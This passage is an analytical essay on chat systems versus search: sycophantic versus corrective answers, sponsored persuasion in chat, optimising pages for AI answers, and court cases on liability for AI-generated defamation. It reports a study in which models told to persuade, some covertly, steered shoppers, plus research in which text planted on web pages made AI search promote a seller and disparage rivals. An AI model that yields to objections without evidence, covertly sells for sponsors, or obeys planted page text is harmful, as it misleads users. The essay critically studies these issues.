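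A chatbot's personality can also change how people feel without clearly changing what they do. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked about a charity with chatbots that differed in optimism, authority and reliance on emotion. People found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent, and felt worse after talking to them, yet tended to give more. Overall, the chatbots' personalities had no detectable effect on decisions to donate.

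These experiments lasted minutes, so they provide little evidence about attachment, which may take months to develop. ChatGPT and Claude can now store details about a user and draw on them in later conversations. Storing the fact that a user takes warfarin is helpful, but storing her belief that melatonin is harmless could do harm if the system keeps choosing facts that support it. None of these experiments tested memory, and their closest measure of attachment was asking people whether they would use the system again.

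### Correction over four turns

Unlike a results page, a chat system can tell a user that her question rests on a mistake, ask what she means and take back something it got wrong, as one did when it argued people out of conspiracy theories. To keep this advantage, it has to change its answer for good reasons, not merely because the user objects.

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and users object to 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, they will object to 18 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so a disputed answer is still right 75% of the time. A system that always gave in would abandon 18 right answers to get rid of 6 wrong ones. It would do better to treat an objection as a reason to check again.

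The difference grows over a conversation. The 68-year-old woman from the earlier example might begin by writing that melatonin must be safe to take every night because the body makes it. An agreeable system would reply that it is natural and gentle. A corrective system would point out that the body also makes insulin, which can be dangerous in the wrong dose, and ask whether she takes any other medicines.

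In her second message, she says she takes warfarin but has used melatonin for a month without trouble. The agreeable system calls this a good sign and says she knows her own body best. The corrective system warns her about bleeding, says a month without trouble is weak evidence, and refers her to her warfarin clinic.

She then objects that her sister takes both and is fine. The agreeable system tells her that this is reassuring and she needn't worry. The corrective system says that her sister's experience doesn't show what is safe for her, and that it would be more reassuring if her clinic knew about the melatonin and had checked how her blood was clotting. A hospital's web page wouldn't have changed in response to her objection either, but she could have closed it and opened another.

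In her fourth message she reports that the clinic has known all along and that last week's blood test was normal. Both systems now tell her that she can carry on as the clinic advised. The corrective system changed its answer because she gave it relevant evidence. She learns nothing from the agreeable system's approval, because it had already approved before she mentioned the test.

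## Paid influence in search results and in conversation

A company can also bias its answers toward whoever pays it. In 1998, before Google sold any advertising, its founders wrote that search engines funded by advertising would tend to favour advertisers over users. Search companies have mostly handled this conflict by separating adverts from ordinary results and labelling them. Separation is harder in a conversation, where the same paragraph can answer a question and recommend a product.

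### How a search advert works

When someone searches for "mattress for back pain", Google runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to appear. The highest bid doesn't always win, because an advert that nobody clicks earns Google nothing. In a simplified version, the search engine multiplies each advertiser's bid per click, *b*, by the estimated chance that the user will click, *q*. The advertiser with the highest product gets the top slot and pays just enough per click to stay ahead of the runner-up:

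price = (*b*₂ × *q*₂) / *q*₁

Suppose one mattress company bids $2 and has a 5% chance of a click, while another bids $3 and has a 2% chance. Multiplying each bid by its chance of a click gives scores of 0.10 and 0.06, so the lower bidder wins and pays $1.20 per click (0.06 ÷ 0.05). Google's actual formula also includes other factors, such as the quality of the page behind the advert. The auction fills only the advertising slots, which are labelled for the user.

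In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats unmarked adverts among search results as potentially deceptive. Its staff issued guidance in 2002, which Engle (2013), an official in its consumer protection bureau, updated in a letter to search companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Updates Guidance to Search Engine Industry*, the letter went to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones, and recommended more prominent shading or a border around adverts. Engle also wanted a text label. The letter, as quoted by eWeek, said the label should state unambiguously that a result is advertising, be large enough to notice, and sit near the result. According to TechRadar's *FTC to search engines*, the principle applies to whatever form search takes "now or in the future", which would seem to include generated answers.

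Many people miss the distinction anyway. Engle cited a 2012 survey by SEOBook, a search marketing site. According to the marketing firm Didit (2013), 62% of the searchers surveyed were unaware of any difference between paid and unpaid results, and only 18% said they could always tell them apart. A direct test is better evidence, because people can misjudge their own abilities. In 2018, Dirk Lewandowski and colleagues published a test that asked a representative sample of 1,000 German internet users to mark the adverts on screenshots of Google's results. Only a small percentage could do so reliably. Google has changed its labels since then, so the figures may be different now.

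### How money can enter a chat

Suppose the woman who sleeps badly asks a chat system which mattress to buy. The company running the system could show a labelled advert below the answer, which is much like a search advert as long as the answer stays the same. It could put a sponsored mattress in the list of recommendations and label that item. Or it could give the model hidden instructions to favour one brand. The model might then explain why that brand's mattress is ideal for her back and mention that the others tend to sag.

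A company can combine these methods, for example by labelling a mattress as sponsored and also telling the model to sell it.

### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked with a shopping assistant based on one of five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software picked one book in five at random to be "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

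Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

| How people chose | Took a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
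| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Instructing the models to sell had a far larger effect than switching from search to chat, and the five models were about equally persuasive. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive model reported any bias, although those who did could usually say which book it had favoured. Hiding the persuasion made it harder to detect but also halved its effect, measured by sales above 20%.

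The experiment shows that a persuasive chat system sells far more than neutral placement in search results, but not how much more it sells than a well-written search advert. The sponsored books on the search page kept their original descriptions, whereas a real search advert carries text that the seller wrote to attract buyers. Putting those books first had no clear effect, since the 22.4% result could easily be chance.

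The models almost always described sponsored books in glowing terms and wrote 67 more words about them than about the others. They rarely made things up. Sales were most closely associated with how the models treated the other books, which they described with caveats and warnings or so flatly that the books sounded unappealing. The models chose these tactics during each conversation, so the tactics may not have caused the sales.

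Participants could then swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no clear difference between groups, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had produced real conviction. However, most people took the dollar even though the average catalogue price was $7.40, so many may not have cared much which book they had picked. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it the first time. The share fell by 3.2 points in the neutral chat group and hardly at all in the search group.

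People choosing a mattress might be more careful than people choosing a free book. But a real advertiser would target customers likely to want the product, which could make persuasion easier. Unsponsored advice may also cost shoppers money. ProMarket describes an experiment in which people who relied on conversational AI for shopping advice tended to spend more without getting better products.

### What companies do and promise

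Google now puts adverts inside AI Mode. In May 2026 it announced tests of two formats in which its Gemini model evaluates a product and displays what Google calls an "independent AI explainer" next to the advertiser's material, under a "Sponsored" label. One of them, Highlighted Answers, places adverts within AI Mode's list of recommendations, according to Thurrott. Google also announced shopping adverts for which Gemini would write a custom text on "why your product may be the right choice", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Shopping Ads, Business Agent For Leads & Direct Offers* (2026). Such a text could be accurate, but its purpose is to give reasons for buying.

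By September, Google was testing AI Mode adverts that look like ordinary replies, with normal text links below the word "Sponsored" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*). The format has a text label but little of the visual contrast that the FTC's staff recommended. In October, Google extended AI Mode adverts to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). It also promised clear labels and began showing adverts after follow-up questions in the United States. American advertisers cannot opt out of these placements (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*). *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) reports that Google plans to bring adverts to the separate Gemini app next and to use what people say in conversation to work out what they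 might buy.

OpenAI promises a stricter separation between adverts and answers. It began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free and low-cost Go plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it promises that adverts will not influence answers, that it will label them and keep them visually separate, and that advertisers will never see anyone's chats. But OpenAI itself uses the current topic, past chats and earlier responses to adverts to choose which advert to show. It also said it would not show adverts near discussions of health, mental health or politics during the test, so the conversation about melatonin and warfarin should contain none. OpenAI can also reject adverts that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice.

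ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. In May, OpenAI introduced payment per click and a website where companies can buy adverts themselves (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). A language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the auction, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). On 31 August, OpenAI reported advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, with adverts available in over 40 countries (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). By December the rate was $3 billion, according to Search Engine Land. OpenAI repeated its promises in August and said its measures of trust had remained strong, but it gave no figures.

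In September OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents", which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. After clicking an advert, a user can talk with an agent that a business sponsors. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, quotes OpenAI's assurance that this conversation is labelled and separate from the user's original one. ChatGPT's own answers can stay neutral under this arrangement, but a user with back pain, for example, may still end up discussing it with an agent sponsored by a mattress company.

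Microsoft has tested adverts in Copilot conversations since late 2025, according to The Keyword. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would carry no adverts and that advertisers would not influence its answers.

### Optimising pages for generated answers

Businesses also try to influence answers without buying adverts. Search engine optimisation means changing a page, or the links that point to it, so that it ranks higher. Some methods help readers, such as giving a page a clear title, while others are closer to cheating, such as paying other websites for links. Marketers use the term generative engine optimisation (GEO) for similar efforts aimed at chat systems and generated summaries.

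A page influences a generated answer only if the system retrieves it and the model then uses it:

average share of answer = P(retrieved) × share of answer when retrieved

Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term "generative engine optimization", reported in 2024 that adding quotations, statistics and citations to a page could raise its visibility in answers by up to 40%. Repeating keywords, an old search-engine tactic, did little. They measured visibility mainly by how much of the answer cited the page, giving more weight to text near the beginning. But their main experiments gave the model the rewritten page along with the other top search results, so they tested only whether the model would use a page it had already received. If a system retrieves a page for one question in five and draws 10% of each of those answers from it, the page's average share across all answers is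 2%. A 40% improvement would raise that share to 2.8%, while getting the system to retrieve the page twice as often would raise it to 4%.

A newer study found smaller gains from the original tactics, Search Engine Land reported in December 2026. This may be partly because companies compete for limited space in the same answer, so if every mattress company adds statistics to its pages, none of them gains much. Marketers' own success stories are hard to trust because a system may use quite different sources when someone repeats the same question, as Grossman and colleagues found. A company that appears in an answer after rewriting its page may have just been lucky.

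More aggressive methods can work, at least on some systems. In 2024 Fredrik Nestaas, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr showed that carefully written text on a web page could get AI search systems to promote the page owner's product and discredit competitors. They pointed out that every seller has a reason to do this, but the answers get worse for everyone if all sellers do it. Unlike an advert, an answer influenced this way carries no label, and the company running the chat system may not know about the influence either.

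### Is a label enough?

A label shows the user that somebody paid. On a results page, that may be all she needs if she notices it, because she can skip the advert, and the advert doesn't change the other results. The same is true of a labelled advert below an independent answer.

A persuasive recommendation is different because it comes with reasons. If she has told the system about her back, her budget and her small bedroom, it can explain how the sponsored mattress suits all three. The reasons may be good, and she may be right to buy it. But she can't tell from the label which reasons the model would have given without the payment, or what it would have said about the other mattresses. In the book experiment, much of the steering seems to have happened in the descriptions of the unlabeled books.

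Labels and an advance warning together reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points in that experiment. The standard errors allow for anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1, so disclosure may well have helped a little. Even a 12-point reduction would have left almost half the participants choosing a sponsored book. The low detection scores are weaker evidence against labels, because the question was about bias, and someone can see the word "Sponsored" and still consider the advice fair.

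After the researchers explained the experiment, people who had seen sponsorship labels gave up their books as often as people who hadn't. A defender of labels could argue that the people who saw them knew about the sponsorship and chose the book anyway, as they were entitled to do. But they apparently hadn't learned everything that mattered to them from the labels, though some may have given up their books because they heard the word "manipulation".

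Salvi and colleagues suggest keeping recommendations separate from commercial goals and letting independent auditors inspect a system's hidden instructions. OpenAI's promise that adverts don't influence answers amounts to the first, but users can't check it. Outsiders could test it by asking ChatGPT for mattress recommendations before and after a company starts to advertise, and comparing how often it recommends that company's mattress with how often it recommends those of similar companies that don't advertise. If only the advertiser's mattress began to appear more often, that would be evidence that advertising influences answers. The test would need many repetitions because answers vary a lot, and it could miss a bias that appears only when users describe their own situation.

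## Who is legally responsible for a false statement?

A false answer can also harm someone who never used the system. Suppose a shopper asks whether a mattress company is a scam and reads, "Yes, it is known for taking payment and not delivering," when the culprit was another company with a similar name. The shopper buys elsewhere, and the company loses that sale, plus others if more people ask the same question. The company could sue a blogger who wrote that sentence for defamation, which roughly means publishing a false claim that damages someone's reputation, but if a language model wrote it, the company can only try to sue the business that runs the model. Courts in Germany and the United States have recently begun to rule on such claims and do not yet agree.

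### Why search engines are liable for so little

The law usually treats a search engine as an intermediary, a service that carries or points to other people's content and is therefore less liable for it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice explained why in a 2018 ruling, which Munich's regional court summarised in a judgment on Google's AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). The web is too large to use sensibly without search engines, which could hardly operate if they had to check that every page was lawful before listing it. Search companies also have no dealings with most of the people who write those pages, so they cannot easily find out whether a claim is true. In Germany, a search company therefore has to act only after someone has pointed out a specific violation that is obvious at first glance.

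People harmed by a false statement on a web page can still sue whoever wrote it. This may not help them much if the author is anonymous or lives abroad, but someone is responsible for the claim.

German courts have been a little stricter about autocomplete. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice considered suggestions that paired a businessman's name with "Scientology" and "fraud". It held Google responsible for them in principle, because Google's own program creates the suggestions from users' past queries. That responsibility begins only once Google knows of a possible violation.

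### The publisher in Munich

The Munich case began in January 2026 with a search for a local publishing house. When someone typed its name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search opened with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into paid subscriptions without their knowledge and often changing names to avoid recognition, and steps readers could take in response. Another search six days later also produced an overview beginning with "Yes". The system had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. One of its main sources was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

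The publisher's lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still gave much the same answer. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. Later overviews corrected the mistake and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

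On 28 May, the Munich court barred Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German law distinguishes between those who directly cause this kind of harm and those who only contribute to it. A search company that lists links normally only contributes. It becomes directly responsible if it makes the content its own, which depends on whether a reasonable average user would think it had taken responsibility for what the text says. Courts are supposed to be cautious about finding that it has.

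The court held Google responsible for the AI overview mainly because of how the overview was written. It had its own wording and structure, with a summary, a list of warning signs and some advice, which none of the linked pages shared. It opened with "Yes", affirming the query, which a list of links cannot do. Most importantly, it made claims that none of the linked pages made, including that the publisher was connected to another company. The court also reasoned that Google had chosen to offer the AI and that only Google could influence its algorithms.

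The court also explained why the usual reasons for protecting search engines did not apply. People can use the web without AI Overviews because search links already make it manageable. Google can also check an overview against its source pages without investigating anyone's business. That check would have exposed the invented connection, though it wouldn't help when an overview accurately repeats a false source.

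Google argued that users could see the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. German courts can hold a publisher responsible for a headline that makes a complete claim by itself, even if the article inside would have corrected the impression. The overview also made a complete claim by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link anyway. This is a good reply to Google, which can hardly offer overviews as a way to save time and also rely on users to verify them.

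Google's right to free speech didn't protect it from liability either. The Munich court classified the sentence about dubious practices as an opinion, and German law protects opinions even when they are unfounded. But the court gave this protection less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and so did not express any person's conviction. It also noted that the opinion rested on false facts. The overview therefore counted as Google's own statement, but not as something Google believed. These two conclusions are compatible, because a company can be responsible for a claim that, on most philosophical accounts of assertion, neither it nor its model has asserted.

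The court rejected some of the publisher's requests. It refused to prohibit the claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector, because the claim was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it true, and the publisher had not shown it to be false. It also refused to prohibit a claim that appeared in neither overview and that readers might at most infer.

The court left open whether Google has to check overviews before anyone complains. It suggested that the duty might begin only with a complaint, but did not need to decide because the publisher had complained by email and through the form. The practical difference from ordinary search may therefore be what Google must do after a complaint. Google has to act on a complaint about a link only if the violation is obvious, whereas a complaint about an overview requires it to compare the overview's text with its sources.

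### The perfumes in Berlin

Four days later, on 1 June, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, rejected a case about both AI Overviews and AI Mode. A perfume company had claimed that Google infringed its trade marks and competed unfairly. It objected to answers about "scent twins", perfumes that imitate the smell of well-known brands. When users asked for scent twins of one of the company's perfumes, the AI named several and linked to their sellers. For some searches, adverts for imitations also appeared above the overview.

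Under EU law, a business infringes a trade mark only if it uses the mark itself. It must have some control over the use, and the use must be connected with its own commercial communication. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google did not use a trade mark when it let advertisers choose the mark as a keyword, even though they paid Google, because Google only provided the technical means.

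The Berlin court reasoned similarly about the AI answers. It held that an attentive user would realise Google had only created a new format for search results, in which AI summarises other people's pages. The many links, extracts and preview images made this clear, so Google did not have to distance itself from the content. The court also held that Google does not steer what the answers say, because their content depends on which published information fits the query according to patterns the AI recognises. The perfume company had not shown that Google favoured its own advertisers.

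The unfair competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume seller are not competitors, and any benefit to the makers of imitations was only a side effect. Google received no payment for the links in the answers. The perfume company might have had a better argument if it had accused Google of failing to act after a complaint, but it expressly told the court that it was not making that claim.

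### Can both courts be right?

| | Munich, 28 May 2026 | Berlin, 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of law | The reputation of companies | Trade marks and unfair competition |
| What users understand | They see a complete answer and have no reason to check it | They see a new format for search results, based on other people's pages |
| Who controls the content | Google, because only it can influence the AI's algorithms | Mostly the people who publish the pages, because Google does not steer the answer |
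| Whether the injured party can sue anyone else | No, because no linked page made the invented claims | The court did not discuss this, but other websites had made the comparisons |

Both courts relied on what a typical user would think, but neither cited evidence about real users. Agarwal and Sen found that people click on fewer links when they see an overview, which fits the Munich court's view that users have little reason to check. However, users can know that they are reading a summary and still not check it. Such a user would have assumed that the law firm had warned people about the publisher, because the Munich overview cited the firm's article. The overview would therefore have misled even the attentive user that the Berlin court had in mind.

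Each court was also partly right about control. Nobody at Google decided what to say about this publisher, but Google decides how its system writes. In Grossman and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini opened its answers to debate questions with yes or no far less often than AI Overviews did, so Google could probably make its overviews less likely to affirm a query. The Berlin court's claim that Google has no influence on the choice of sources seems too strong, because Google's ranking systems help select them. The court was probably right on the narrower point that mattered for a trade mark case, since it had no evidence that Google chose sources for its own commercial benefit.

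The cases differ most clearly in whether the injured party could sue anyone else. The perfume company could try to sue the businesses that compared their products with its perfumes, but the publisher could not sue the law firm because the firm's warning never mentioned the publisher. The Munich court reasoned that nobody would be responsible if Google were not.

The two outcomes are therefore compatible, because a company could be responsible for a false statement about a publisher without using a perfume maker's trade mark in its own advertising. But the courts' reasoning conflicts, because both asked whether Google had made the content its own and answered differently. If rewording and restructuring information is enough, as one part of the Munich judgment suggests, nearly every generated summary is Google's own statement, including those in the perfume case. Vetrugno considers the falsehood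 in the Munich case ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

Google said in June that it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No decision on that appeal seems to have appeared by early December. Both judgments come from courts of first instance, so other German courts don't have to follow them. Both also concern interim injunctions, which German law does not allow to reach the Federal Court of Justice, so that court could settle the question only if someone brings a full lawsuit.

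### Section 230 and the misleading extract

In the United States, search engines get most of their protection from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) explains that Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a person defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue that person but not Meta, which owns Facebook. Unlike the German rule, this protection normally continues after the service receives a complaint.

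The protection doesn't cover content that the service itself helps to create. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a user and a service can both be responsible for the same text. Courts generally ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the text unlawful. In a 2008 case about the flatmate-finding site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court gave the example of an editor who removes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a work of art. That edit contributes materially because it turns a denial into an accusation, whereas correcting the spelling of a libel would not.

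*O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a 2016 federal appeals court decision, shows how much Section 230 protects ordinary search. A man sued for $19.2 trillion after he searched for his own name on Google and found an extract that seemed to connect him with a case of indecency with a child. The linked document listed many Texas court decisions, and his own unrelated case came immediately after the indecency case. Google's extract had joined the end of one entry to the start of the next.

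The court held that Section 230 protected Google because someone else had written the text, and Google's automatic trimming and formatting did not materially contribute to anything unlawful in it. It also held that Google could leave the extract up after the man complained.

As in the Munich case, a program mistakenly joined information about different parties. But the extract only placed two pieces of text side by side, and anyone who opened the page could see that they were about separate cases. A language model might have turned the same page into a sentence nobody had written before, such as "This man was tried for indecency with a child".

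### Ranking an advert and writing one

On 24 March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, ruled in two cases in which these activities are unusually easy to tell apart. Goldman compares the cases in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. Both involved fraudulent Facebook adverts for cheap Chinese shares. The fraudsters wanted to push up the price so that they could sell their own shares.

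In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts more widely. Seeborg dismissed the case under Section 230 because the fraudsters alone had decided the adverts' content. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs also alleged that Meta's AI tool, Advantage+ Creative, had generated some of the text and images. If an advertiser asked to promise enormous weekly returns, for example, the tool would write several versions of the advert. Seeborg refused to dismiss this case under Section 230. He acknowledged that the tool would not have written such text without the fraudsters' prompts, but he considered the language "still the creation of Meta".

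Goldman, who teaches law at Santa Clara University, suggests that on one reading of this decision, Section 230 may protect model output that repeats existing material word for word but not output that adds something new. That reading would protect Google in *O'Kroley* but not for the invented claims in Munich.

However, the *Bouck* plaintiffs had only alleged that Meta's tool wrote false statements, and they never got the chance to prove it. On 11 June Seeborg dismissed their case because a federal law bars suits of this kind under state law when they concern false statements that led people to buy securities. The plaintiffs had argued that Meta helped write the false statements in order to get around Section 230, but that argument brought their case under the securities law. The March ruling therefore indicates how one judge sees generated text, but it didn't lead to a finding that Meta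 was liable, and other courts don't have to follow it.

### The radio host and the disclaimers

Losing Section 230 would not automatically make AI companies liable, because a plaintiff still has to prove defamation. *Walters v. OpenAI* shows how difficult this can be. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Frederick Riehl, a journalist, used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit brought by an American gun-rights organisation. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it could not read documents on the internet. He kept trying, and it eventually produced a summary saying that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the organisation's money. Riehl established within an hour and a half that the lawsuit had nothing to do with embezzlement.

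Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled against him without a trial. It gave three reasons, none based on Section 230. The first was that the text did not defame Walters, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. OpenAI's terms of use and other notices warned that ChatGPT could be wrong, and Riehl knew from experience that it could make things up. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the court's conclusion that such a user would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it".

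The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. The judge held that a publisher is not negligent just because it knows it can make mistakes, the ABA Journal reports, rejecting the argument by Walters's lawyer that a careful company would not release a system that invents accusations against people. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. Because Walters was a public figure, American law also required him to meet the higher standard of "actual malice" by proving that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

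Finally, Walters had suffered no loss. He admitted that the output had not damaged him, and he had never asked OpenAI to correct it.

The disclaimers therefore helped OpenAI by making the accusation less believable and by showing that the company had taken some care. But other evidence also supported both points. Riehl had a copy of the complaint, knew the organisation well, and had just seen ChatGPT say it couldn't read the document. A shopper who asks about a mattress company has no such reasons for doubt. If general warnings alone were enough, an AI company could avoid most defamation claims by putting the same sentence under every answer, including the accurate ones it wants people to believe.

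Courts may also find it harder to assume that users do not believe chat systems. Tedone (2026) argues in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* that this assumption will become less plausible as people rely more on generative AI at work and in daily life. Greater accuracy also weakens the assumption, because a reasonable person has more reason to believe a system that is usually right. An AI company that reduces errors may therefore have fewer false statements to defend, but find it harder to argue that nobody should have believed those that remain.

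### The activist and the ignored complaints

Robby Starbuck, a conservative American activist, has got further with his lawsuit against Google. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss it on 24 July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Starbuck lists 22 occasions between August and October 2025 on which he says Google's AI systems invented serious accusations against him, including sexual assault and a criminal record. He says they also made up sources. Google does not claim that the accusations against him are true.

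Google argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the statements, that Google acted with actual malice, or that he suffered any harm. It did not invoke Section 230, and it accepted for this stage of the case that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide either issue. She only had to decide whether Starbuck's account, if true, could possibly support his claim, which is a low standard in Delaware.

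Some of Starbuck's evidence looks weak. He says that Google's AI admitted to showing false statements about him to 2,843,917 people, and to being deliberately biased against people Google's executives dislike. A language model generates such "admissions" in the same way as its other text, and normally has no access to records of what other users have seen. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constantly making things up. Adams replied that the claims were at least possible, and that the parties could examine them once they had gathered evidence.

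His complaints to Google are probably more important. He had told the company about earlier false statements in 2023 and 2024, and wrote to its legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, shortly before the first of the 22 statements. If he can prove that the responsible people at Google knew the accusations were false and could have stopped them, he may be able to show actual malice. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the output Riehl received would probably be false.

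Adams also postponed deciding what effect disclaimers have, because she did not yet know which warnings Google had shown to which users. She noted that the Georgia court ruled on *Walters* only after the parties had gathered evidence on that question. Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, so Starbuck may not need to identify a reader like Riehl and show that the reader was fooled.

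Starbuck does need to show what other people saw, which is harder with generated answers than with a web page. A page usually stays the same for everyone until someone edits it, but a chat system may write something different for each user. The publisher in Munich used saved copies of the overviews to show this. So far, Starbuck can point to two unnamed people who asked him about false claims they had read, and his lawyer acknowledged that identifying them could be difficult. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that he brought a similar case against Meta in 2025 and later dropped it.

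Another lawsuit may test the law more directly, because the plaintiff says it lost business. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, LTL LED claims that a Google AI tool falsely reported that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. The company says that the cited sources did not support this and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. It wants more than $100 million. A federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026.

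### Should generated text have immunity?

The case for immunity begins with *O'Kroley*, where Section 230 protected Google from liability for a misleading extract that its software had edited automatically. A generated summary also shortens other people's pages, so a defender of immunity can ask why rewording them should make so much difference. If a summary accurately reports a blogger's accusation against a mattress company, the blogger is still the source, and the company can still sue the blogger.

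Liability could also deprive users of true warnings. A company like Google cannot predict every answer its system will give, so if any answer could lead to a lawsuit, it might stop the system from saying anything negative about named people and businesses. Brown argues that the legal risk would be hardest on small companies, and points out that users can deliberately provoke a false statement. Jess Miers, a law professor she quotes, says it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user has deliberately got around its reasonable precautions.

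The strongest argument against immunity is that Section 230 protects services only from responsibility for someone else's information. When a model invents an accusation, no one else provided it. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, told *The Washington Post* in 2023 that it would not be a defence when ChatGPT creates illegal content.

A company might reply that the chatbot is the other content provider. But a chatbot has no money and nobody can sue it, so this would leave the injured person with no remedy. Brown reports that the law professor Eugene Volokh made this objection in 2023. The Munich court reasoned similarly in 2026. Miers adds that chatbots are not independent actors, because their developers control them closely and their answers reflect the developers' editorial choices.

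Refusing immunity would also be less drastic than it sounds, at least in the United States. Section 230 played no part in Walters's loss, and the *Bouck* plaintiffs overcame it and still lost. A company that takes reasonable care and corrects mistakes promptly would have good defences against most claims. The Munich publisher did not have to prove that Google was at fault, but it sought only an order to stop Google from repeating the claims, not damages. Such an order costs a company much less than a large damages award, so there is less reason to require proof of fault.

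On balance, immunity makes sense when an answer accurately reports a named source, because the source can be held responsible for the claim, but it makes much less sense when the system added the claim. However, a company would often need a lawsuit to establish which kind of answer it had given, and part of the value of Section 230 is that it ends weak cases early. Miers thinks lawmakers will eventually need to design a new kind of immunity for generative AI. In 2023, two American senators proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230 altogether. Brown opposes this because she thinks courts should work out the exceptions case by case.

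### From pointing to speaking

Under these rulings, a search result is most likely to count as the search company's own statement when the company adds a claim to it. If Google lists a blog post that calls the mattress company a scam, it only points to the blogger's claim. If Google's extract confusingly runs together complaints about two companies, *O'Kroley* suggests that an American court would still protect Google. If Google generates a summary claiming that the mattress company cheated customers, when none of the summary's sources mentions the company, the Munich judgment and the March ruling in *Bouck* both suggest that the statement is Google's own.

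New wording has a weaker and less certain effect. The Berlin court saw a summary of other people's pages as a kind of search result, regardless of who chose the words. The Munich court was stricter and held Google responsible even for complaints about the publisher that may have come from customer reviews, because the overview had restated them in words that did not appear in the reviews. Attributing the complaints to the reviewers might have helped Google.

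Replying directly to the user's question also makes an answer look more like the company's own statement. The publisher's case would have been weaker if the overview had begun with "Here are some pages about this publisher" instead of "Yes", though the invented connection would probably still have been enough for the court.

A conversation can make a false statement more persuasive or less credible, depending on what the system has already told the user. A warning can make the statement less credible if it gives the user a reason to doubt that particular claim. When ChatGPT told Riehl that it could not open his link, it gave him a better reason for doubt than any general notice could. If ChatGPT had instead claimed to have read the document and repeated the accusation when Riehl questioned it, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that he could not reasonably have believed the accusation.

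## Responsibility for advice that harms the user

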